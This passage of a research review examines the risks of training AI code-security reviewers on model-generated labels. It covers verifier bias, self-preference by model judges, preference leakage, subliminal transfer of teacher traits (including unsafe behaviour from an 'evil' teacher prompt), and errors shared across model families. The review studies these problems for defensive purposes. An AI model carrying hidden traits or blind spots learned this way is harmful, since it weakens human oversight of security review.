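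Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, added a review step to the loop. They retrained four code models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, for five rounds, using 5,000 of each model's own programs per round. Some runs had no filter. Others kept only programs that passed a fixed check, such as compiling, or the quarter that the model itself scored highest. Every model ended below its starting point under every filter.

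For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the share of problems solved on the programming test HumanEval+ fell from 37% to 4% without a filter, to 10% with the compile check, and to 12% with self-scoring. The self-scoring result is surprising because, by round five, 32% of the programs that self-scoring accepted ran successfully, compared with 33% without a filter and 90% with the compile check. On another test, MBPP+, self-scoring did slightly worse than no filter.

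Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model. Their results only partly support this, because the outside checks didn't stop the decline either, and self-scoring gave the best HumanEval+ result for three of the four models. But the outside checks were weak, since a program can compile and still solve the wrong problem or contain a vulnerability. The models are also small by current standards, and the tests measure whether code works, not whether a reviewer finds flaws.

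### When an imperfect verifier is enough

A verifier is any check that accepts or rejects generated data before training. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good it has to be. In their theory the inputs are real, and a generator gives each one a yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The accepted data then contains correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, so the correct ones are in the majority if

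p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training below this breakdown point gives the best possible classifier. Above it, the model learns to predict the opposite of the true label.

Suppose 60% of the labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps 80% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 labels, 32 correct and 18 wrong ones remain. The breakdown point with this verifier is 73% wrong labels, so training succeeds even though the verifier makes many mistakes. Without a verifier, the breakdown point is 50%, so training on the same labels would fail.

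Feng and colleagues trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, and their results show why an outside check can help so much. The model's usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of the matrices. When it searched for 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the candidate it ranked highest was that accurate for only 19%. The model could often produce a good answer but not identify it. Training a new model on ten million unchecked answers made it worse than the original, while filtering the answers with a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy.

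A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In a test on news summaries, the newer Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on the Llama 2 summaries it selected worked no better than training on a random selection. Training on the summaries Llama 2 selected from its own output produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues explain that this model improved because self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn and because the summaries covered articles the original model had not trained on. They recommend estimating the breakdown point before training, which requires knowing how often the verifier keeps correct answers and how often it keeps wrong ones.

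That estimate can still be misleading, because it averages over all kinds of flaw. Suppose 40 of 1,000 code changes lack a permission check. A generator labels all 40 "safe" and makes 60 other mistakes. A verifier rejects those 60 labels and accepts the rest. It keeps every correct label and 40% of the wrong ones, so the breakdown point is 71%, well above the generator's 10% error rate. Yet every change in the accepted data that lacks a permission check is labelled "safe", and a model trained on that data will learn to label such changes "safe" too. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, point out that Feng and colleagues' theory treats wrong labels as random noise. That assumption fails when the generator and verifier both miss the same kind of flaw, as they do here.

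### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi and colleagues studied a verifier with systematic errors. The task is to estimate the coefficients θ* of a linear regression from noisy data. The verifier has its own approximation of the coefficients, centred on θ_c, and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the prediction from θ_c. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. The first estimate comes from real data. In each later round, the current estimate generates new data, the verifier filters it, and the next estimate uses only the accepted points.

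Their short-term theorem gives the error after one round. For a single coefficient, and leaving out a small remainder, the expected squared error is the noise variance times

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₁m₃ + m₂²)/μ²

Here n₁ is the number of accepted synthetic points, and μ² grows with the amount of real data. The factor m₂ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the filter reduces random error. The terms m₁ and m₃ reflect the verifier's bias and are zero if the verifier is unbiased. The corresponding figure for the original estimate is 1/μ².

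If μ² is 100, the original figure is 0.01. With 800 accepted points, an unbiased verifier and m₂ = 0.7, it falls to about 0.006. But if a biased verifier makes m₁ as large as 0.1, the m₁² term alone is 0.01, so the round makes the estimate worse. More synthetic data doesn't fix this, because it reduces only the first term.

In the long run, the estimate moves to θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that its distance from θ_c shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from random error that vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges to. If the verifier is unbiased, the estimate therefore converges to the true value.

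With a slightly biased verifier, the loop can improve the estimate for several rounds and then make it worse. Suppose the true coefficient is 1.0, the verifier's centre is 1.1 and the first estimate is 0.7. If the distance to the centre shrinks by 30% per round, the next five estimates are 0.82, 0.90, 0.96, 1.00 and 1.03, and later ones approach 1.1. A team that measured only the first four rounds would see steady progress. The final estimate is still closer to the true value than 0.7 was, but a team that started at 0.95 would end up further from it than where they began.

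This suggests that repeated retraining could make a reviewer lose skills, which one-off labelling doesn't do. Suppose the first version learned from human labels to recognise missing permission checks. If every later version trains only on data accepted by a verifier that can't recognise them, the reviewer may gradually lose that skill. Security review is far from linear regression, so this is an analogy, but it applies to a plausible pipeline.

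Yi and colleagues also tested an image generator that started with only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, it came close to a model trained on all 60,000 pictures. The strongest verifier had itself been trained on those 60,000 pictures, so the loop was still receiving information from real data. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer pictures, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse. They also note that their verifier rejected a disproportionate share of the kinds of image that were harder to generate.

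Even an unbiased verifier may not reduce a model's error. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a linear regression in which the verifier has the true answers and accepts every generated answer within a distance δ of them. The generator adds random noise to its answers, much as a language model varies its responses. If the noise is smaller than δ, and δ is smaller than the model's typical error, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already handles well, so the model's error stays at about its original level.

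More varied answers help because some of them will be close to the truth by chance. If δ is small enough compared with the noise, the original error shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor that depends on the amount of data. If δ is ten times the noise, cutting the error by a fixed proportion takes on the order of 100 rounds. Too much noise also hurts. A check that is too strict can hurt when training updates only some of the coefficients, because it leaves few examples. In a test on sentence-similarity scores, an intermediate noise level and threshold worked best.

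### A verifier with the same blind spot

Filtering can only reweight what the generator produces. In Song and colleagues' formula, an answer's share of the accepted data is proportional to the probability that the generator produces it times the probability that the verifier accepts it, so no verifier can add an answer that the generator has zero probability of producing.

Suppose a generator correctly explains a missing permission check 1% of the time and otherwise calls the change safe. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct explanations and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an explanation is correct by nine. If each new model reproduces the accepted data exactly, the share of correct explanations rises from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. A verifier that accepts both kinds equally often leaves the share at 1%. A verifier that misses the same flaws as the generator may accept wrong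 explanations more often than correct ones. If it accepts 10% of correct explanations and 90% of wrong ones, the share falls to 0.1% after one round.

Song and colleagues prove the middle case in general. If a model gives all its own output the same chance of acceptance, training on the accepted output is identical to training without a filter. They also prove that an AI verifier can replace human review if its acceptance probabilities stay close to the human ones. They must be close for every item, so high average agreement with human reviewers is not enough if the verifier's probabilities are far off on some items.

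A perfect verifier would reject all 40 "safe" labels on changes with missing permission checks. If the team then discards those changes, the next reviewer gets no examples of the flaw. If the labels are yes-or-no, the team can simply keep the changes and reverse the labels. A rejected explanation can't be reversed, so a person or a model without the blind spot has to write the correct one.

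## Experiments with models tested or trained on data from themselves and their relatives

The theory predicts when a flawed answer key will inflate a model's score, but not by how much in practice. Researchers have measured this inflation by having models take tests they wrote themselves and grade other models trained on their output. Related experiments examine what else a model passes on through the data it writes. Almost all of these experiments use mathematics, translation or general chat, so their results apply to vulnerability labels mainly by analogy.

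### Models that take their own tests

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, with answer keys. Every model then took every test. Some tests are harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. A model's self-bias is this relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a human-made test.

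Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests. A model that gets 60% on the human-made test and 66% on the one it made has relative scores of 1.0 and 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1. The actual self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The figures for single models are less reliable than these averages because two of the seven models had probably seen the human-made mathematics test during training, and four had probably seen the language test. This raises their scores on the human-made tests, which makes their self-bias look too small and the other models look more biased by comparison.

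Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time to separate three causes.

| Cause | Questions | Labels | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels: the model repeats its labelling mistakes when it answers | Human | Model's own | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain: the model asks about things it is good at | Model's own, reworded by a "human" | "Human" | 0.025 | 0.008 |
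| Language style: the model finds its own wording easier | Human, reworded by the model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong labels account for 67% of the total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are rough, because the three parts add up to more than the self-bias they should explain (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). The "human" in the second row was also a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, because having people annotate so many tests was impractical. The figure for wrong labels doesn't depend on o3-mini, since it uses existing questions and labels from people. It is also the most relevant figure here, because a model that labels real code changes is also answering questions it didn't write.

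Yuan and colleagues also prove that, averaged over a group of models, self-labelling never lowers the expected score. Suppose model A calls a code change vulnerable in 90% of its runs, and model B calls it vulnerable in 20%. A agrees with its own earlier label 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and B agrees with its own 68% of the time. Each agrees with the other's label only 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of the time. The advantage grows with the squared differences between the models' answer probabilities and doesn't depend on the true answer. If all the models answer alike, the advantage is zero, even if they are all wrong.

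### Mixing several generators

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Silencer, combines tests written by several models into one. The models first pool their ideas for topics and reword each other's questions. Each model then reconsiders its labels after reading every other model's answer and reasoning. When Silencer combines the tests, it gives more weight to those whose scores agree with the combined result.

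Across all settings, Silencer reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-made ones from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. In mathematics, revising questions and labels reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100, and combining the tests then reduced it to 0.014. Label accuracy, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Silencer therefore leaves most wrong labels in place but mixes those from many models, so no single model benefits much.

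Combining labels from several models works if the models make different mistakes. Suppose seven models each label a seventh of a set of code changes, and 42 of the changes lack a permission check. If only one model overlooks missing permission checks, about six of the 42 get the wrong label, and the other models' answers may correct even those. If all seven overlook them, all 42 get the wrong label, and when a model reconsiders its label, the other six models' answers agree with it. The scores from a model that did recognise the flaw would fit the combined result less well, so they would tend to count for less.

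Measuring self-bias would not reveal an error that all the models share. Such an error raises all their scores, so it largely cancels when Yuan and colleagues divide by the reference average. A self-bias near zero therefore shows that a test scores the models on equal terms, which is enough to rank them, but a reviewer with 80% recall on that test may still find fewer than 80% of the flaws.

### Writing the test and grading it

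A program can grade short mathematical answers by comparing them with a key. When answers are free-form, a model often grades them as well as writing the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how much writing the test and grading it each contribute, mainly in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 source texts per language pair, and all three translated every text.

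A separate scoring program graded the translations to isolate the bias from writing the texts. The bias from grading was isolated by having the models grade translations of human-written texts. In the full version, one model both wrote the texts and graded the translations. Each grader's scores give a ranking from 1 (best) to 3, averaged over the texts. The table shows the full version's results for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish.

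| Translator | Gemini writes and grades | GPT-4.1 writes and grades | Claude writes and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model ranks itself first. Anyone who used one of these tests to choose a translator would choose the model that made the test.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two, so a negative number means that it favours itself. When the models only wrote, self-bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. When they both wrote and graded, it was −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but they don't simply add up, since GPT-4.1's self-bias was stronger when it only graded (−0.44) than when it did both.

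Part of the writing bias came from repetitive text. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's source texts repeated phrases many times, and models translated their own garbled texts better than their competitors did. Selecting the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the writing bias for all three models. In a chat task with English and Korean prompts, self-bias almost disappeared for Gemini and Claude but stayed at about −0.2 for GPT-4.1.

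Models write common programming languages fluently, so code may be more like English than like Bemba in this respect. People also wrote most of the code under review in SecPRBench, so grading is the more likely source of bias there. But a model also drafted the benchmark's reference explanations, and Xu and colleagues didn't test that task separately. They also treat the other two models' opinion as the truth, so their measure can't detect a mistake that all three models share.

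### Judges that favour their students

A judge may also favour a model that learned from the judge's own output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of the students' answers to general chat questions.

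The preference leakage score measures how much each judge favors its own student compared with the other judge. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 40%. GPT-4o's figure exceeds the 50% average by a fifth, or 20%. The score averages this 20% with the corresponding figure for Gemini and its student.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The near-zero result could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama are both fair or that they have similar preferences and so favour the same student, and the score can't show which.

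Li, Sun and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, but only for Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between data writer and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the writer itself learned from the judge's output, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | 22.3% |
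| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The bias barely weakens when the data passes through an intermediate model. The origin of training data is often unclear after one or two steps, so a team may have the problem without knowing it. Choosing a judge from a different model series by the same company helped considerably in this experiment, but one pair of model families is weak evidence for a general rule.

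The score rose with the share of the related model's answers in the training set, and there was no safe threshold. When the large model only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from those choices, the score was 5.2%. Choosing between two answers is closer to yes-or-no labelling than writing full answers is, so bare vulnerability labels may transmit less of this bias than model-written explanations.

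Much of what the judges rewarded was style. They couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. In a later test with GPT-4o and Gemini students, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing. A judge that must match a finding against a specific root cause should be less affected by such preferences than one that picks the better chat answer.

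### Self-preference and missed flaws in code

Experiments on code also suggest that style explains models' apparent preference for their own work. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution to a programming problem over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also preferred Claude's solution, but only 63% and 64% of the time. When exactly one solution had a docstring (a built-in description of what the code does), Claude chose the documented one 84% of the time. After the researchers removed such surface differences, no judge showed a significant preference for its own work.

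A model's preference for its own work may be even weaker when a program can check the answer. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models reject a correct fix to their own draft more often than a fresh model does, and found little or no such effect in four models.

Missing a flaw is a different failure from preferring a style, and the evidence on it is weaker. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had five models review 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical solver had shown to be vulnerable. The models recognised the flaw in 70 of them (79%). Mistral Large caught all 17 of its flaws, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18. So a model that writes a flaw can often recognise it when asked. But the test contained no safe code, so a model that flags everything would get a perfect score. Blain and Noiseux also didn't have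 the models review each other's code, so the test doesn't show whether authorship made a difference.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024) found that models fixed insecure code from other models slightly more often than their own. The paper suggests that a model keeps returning to the programming patterns it learned in training. This fits the idea that models have a blind spot for their own insecure code, but the difference was small and all four models tested are now old.

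### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The biases described so far come from visible features of the data, such as wrong labels or a recognisable style. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can also pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything except numbers and trained a student on the lists. The student often chose the owl when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers concluded that, with number lists, this happens only if the teacher and student started from the same base model.

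Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tied it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. They found no transfer when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in only 13%, close to the 9% for a model without this training.

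In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected part of this. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that smaller add-ons transfer more. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. Penalties that keep a student close to its original state also strengthened the transfer. Full retraining can transfer the trait too, but it needs far more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) produced transfer without LoRA by changing the teacher's internal activity directly. The effect therefore isn't just a by-product of LoRA, but it varies greatly with the training settings.

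More data also makes a teacher's particular trait easier to distinguish in the student. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on data from teachers that each favoured one of 16 animals. Only two of the 16 animals stood out from all the alternatives in the students' answers after training on 1,000 examples, compared with 14 after training on 40,000. They also gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and trained students on its filtered, unrelated output. Human raters judged 38% of the answers from the student trained on 40,000 examples to be unsafe, compared with 3% for a control student. A small trial run could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

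A shared base model also now looks less necessary for transfer. Dong and colleagues found transfer between different model families, though it was noisier, and Feng, Springer and colleagues found weak transfer. Choosing a labeller from another family should therefore reduce the risk but not remove it.

If blind spots spread in the same way, auditing the labels wouldn't be enough. A team could remove every wrong label about permission checks, and the student might still learn to overlook those checks from the correct labels that remain. No experiment has tested this. The traits in these studies are mostly preferences that researchers gave the teacher on purpose, while a blind spot is a missing skill. A student with the same base model as its teacher probably shares many of its blind spots before any training, so it would be hard to tell what the labels added.

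### Experiments with vulnerability data

Teams already train vulnerability detectors on the output of larger models. In *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025), GPT-4o writes the labelled examples and explanations used to train smaller models. The closest experiment to the question here is in *From SFT to RL* (2026), where Li, Yu and Wang trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on explanations from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The vulnerability labels came from CVE records and patches, so the experiment shows what a small model learns from another model's explanations when the labels come from elsewhere.

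They compared two ways of producing the explanations. In one, the teacher sees only the code and makes eight attempts, and a judge model keeps the explanations that match the CVE record. In the other, the teacher also sees the CVE record and the patch, and writes an explanation that leads to the known answer. Their main score is the share of attempts in which the student both finds the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognises that the patched version doesn't have it. Students trained by the first method scored about three times as high as those trained by the second. Students trained by the second method invented CVE IDs and vulnerability types, apparently because they had learned to repeat information that the teacher could see and they couldn't.

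The first method discards what it rejects, so the student gets no training on flaws that the teacher misses in all eight attempts.

A second stage of training partly made up for this. The student wrote its own answers, and a judge rewarded those that matched the CVE record. The student's score rose from 15.0% after imitation to 21.1%, almost equal to the teacher's 21.6%. When each model had eight attempts per pair, the student solved 47% of pairs at least once and the teacher 42%. The student must therefore have solved some pairs that the teacher didn't, which suggests that external labels can help a student learn to solve cases its teacher misses.

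Li, Yu and Wang also checked 400 verdicts by hand for each of three candidate judges. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 answers, mostly because the student had named a plausible type of vulnerability but explained it incorrectly. GPT-OSS-120B made one mistake and became the judge that gave the rewards in training. The student could therefore have learned to write answers that this particular judge favored. To check this, the researchers had a second judge, Qwen3.5-122B, grade the final student, and it gave nearly the same score (20.9%).

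That is some evidence against a large grading bias when the judge has an outside reference. But the second judge belongs to the same model family as the student, so the two judges could favour the student for different reasons and still agree. The hand check doesn't settle this, because its 400 answers came from the original Qwen3-4B, not the final student.

No published experiment seems to measure self-bias in vulnerability labels themselves. Such an experiment would need code changes with inputs that trigger the vulnerabilities, and several models to label the changes. Researchers would train one reviewer on each model's labels, then score every reviewer against each model's labels and against labels established independently of the models. Repeating this with reviewers built on different base models would help show which blind spots a reviewer learned from its training labels and which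 it already had.

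## How far different models make the same mistakes, in general tests and in security review

Choosing a labeller from a different model family than the reviewer helps avoid shared blind spots only to the extent that the two families make different mistakes. Most studies of how often models make the same mistakes use exam-style questions, because those come with correct answers. Two studies from late 2026 examine this in security review of real code, using vulnerability reports and fixes as the source of correct answers.

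### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

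Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models making random mistakes would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Some of this excess would exist even if the models had nothing in common, because many questions have one especially tempting wrong option.

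On the Hugging Face questions, a pair's agreement was about 7 points higher if both models came from the same company, and about 8 points higher if they shared a base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two Helm models from different companies agree on about 74% of their joint mistakes if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with only 54% for two models from the same company that are both one standard deviation less accurate than average.

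This measure suits written explanations, because a reviewer gets credit for a wrong diagnosis if the reference explanation contains the same one. It doesn't apply to yes-or-no labels, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. For those labels, the relevant measure is how often both models err on the same item.

Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges, scoring the other models against each judge's answers. This raised the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones. For example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, including 4 of the 20 that the judge misses. It loses credit for those 4, but if it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of the 16 questions they both miss, it gains 9.6 points and scores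 65.6. A stronger model answers 90 correctly, including 12 of the 20 that the judge misses. At the same rate of agreement, it loses 12 points and gains 4.8, so it scores 82.8. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to about 17.

### Judges and labellers that err differently

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are accurate. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

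CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, their chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%. If they agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is 0.28, where zero means no more agreement than chance.

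Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

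Similarity also matters when one model is trained on another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger "student" models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the labellers' 79.2%. Students gained more on tasks where they had differed more from the labeller before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it dropped to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between labeller and student, so that difference explains part of the pattern.

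To see what the students had learned from the labellers, the researchers also trained a second version of each student on correct labels. On test items that the labeller got right and this second version got wrong, the student trained on the labeller's answers was right 42% of the time, so it had picked up some knowledge that correct labels alone did not bring out. On items that the labeller got wrong and the second version got right, the student trained on the labeller's answers was right 72% of the time, so it avoided most of the labeller's mistakes on those items. A labeller that makes different mistakes from the reviewer therefore seems better for training as well as for scoring.

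Labellers that make different mistakes may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the result doesn't show how similar the mistakes of today's strongest models are.

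### Whether a different model family helps

Gorbett and colleagues tested the precaution directly on true-or-false claims, using 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For this comparison, they took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them.

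The joint error rate is the overlap expected from independent errors plus the excess from correlated ones. In the three families with more than one model, pairs within a family had an expected overlap of 4.9% and an excess of 4.9%. Pairs across these families had an expected overlap of 5.1% and an excess of 3.8%, so pairing models from different families reduced only the excess, by about one percentage point.

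Even this small benefit may not be real, because it disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35) than within them (0.42), but joint acceptance was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes sense to measure the specific pair being used. Accuracy can also matter more than independence. Two models that each miss 10% of flaws, with an error correlation of 0.4, miss the same 4.6% of flaws, while two that each miss 25%, with independent errors, miss the same 6.3%.

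Judges in larger panels also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes by the standard formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Models with different designs can also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only the probabilities of the permitted answers, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge,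 even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. Some of these shared "errors" may come from the labels, though, because human raters can follow conventions that aren't in the written rubric.

### What contradictions can reveal without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues test for shared errors without labels by counting the pairs of opposite claims where two models each accept both claims. This count misses consistent shared mistakes, because they look the same as agreement on the truth. It also gives no useful upper bound on shared errors, since every claim that both models accept could be false.

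How much the test catches depends on the models. After adjusting for a general tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that it caught between 30% and 78% of the falsehoods that models jointly accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. Training a labeller to be consistent can therefore keep the test from detecting the errors it shares with other models, without removing those errors.

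### Eight reviewers and 265 real flaws

SecPRBench, from Yang and colleagues, lets us see this overlap in security review. The researchers narrowed more than 7,000 records of security problems to 265 cases whose fixes date from January 2025 to June 2026. A reviewer gets the code change, its commit message and the repository, but not the project's history, the vulnerability report or web access. Most of the changes introduced the flaw, while seven were failed attempts to fix it. Replaying inputs that trigger the flaws confirmed most of the labels.

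The table shows recall for the eight reviewers. The last column gives the share of each reviewer's misses where it reported a problem in a file containing the flaw but described the wrong mechanism.

| Reviewer | All 265 flaws | Memory safety (125) | Logic errors (86) | Misses with the right file, wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | 61.9% |
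| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 55.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | 61.5% |

All eight models do worse on logic errors, in which the program does the wrong thing without corrupting memory. Recall also falls from 70% for flaws with one relevant file to 39% for those with five or more. The models thus share some weaknesses across broad categories of flaws.

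Together, the eight reviewers find 242 flaws (91.3%) and miss 23. Yang and colleagues report that independent errors would leave fewer than one flaw that everyone misses. Multiplying the eight miss rates gives about 0.05. The same calculation works for smaller groups:

| Reviewers | Flaws that all of them missed | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol, GPT-5.6 sol | 59 | 28 |
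| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 | 27 | 3.5 |
| The same three and Opus 5.5 | 24 | 0.9 |
| All eight | 23 | 0.05 |

The two GPT models' results show how badly this could distort a model-written answer key. GPT-6 sol missed only four of the 148 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found. If GPT-5.6 sol had labelled these changes by reviewing them, and only its 148 finds had counted as vulnerable, GPT-6 sol would have scored 97% recall instead of its true 76%. If GPT-6 sol had written the labels in the same way, GPT-5.6 sol would have scored 71% instead of 56%.

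Pooling labellers from other companies would reduce the problem but not remove it. Grok, GPT-6 sol and GLM together found 238 flaws, and Opus 5.5 found only three that they all missed. If the answer key contained only those 238 flaws, Opus would score 81% instead of 74%. These calculations leave out false alarms, which SecPRBench doesn't measure. They also assume that the labellers see only the code. A labeller that also has the vulnerability report and the fix should make fewer mistakes.

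Yang and colleagues give four possible reasons for the 23 joint misses: the flaws may be hard, the judge's criteria may be too strict, the judge may make the same mistake repeatedly, or the models may have learned from the same data. Their comparison can't show which of these apply.

Finding some of the 23 flaws seems to depend on search effort. Opus 5.5 found six of them when it ran in Anthropic's Defending Code harness, a program that guides the model through a longer security review, so it can recognise at least those six. But each successful report contained between 14 and 32 findings, so a developer would have had to read a lot to find the right one.

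### Wrong diagnoses and the judge's part in them

In 68% of misses across all eight models, the model flagged the right file but misdiagnosed the bug. In one case, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program later frees. All eight models reported a problem in that file. Four reported that the program fails to free the memory, a different and usually less serious bug, and the three GPT models labeled the line a logic error.

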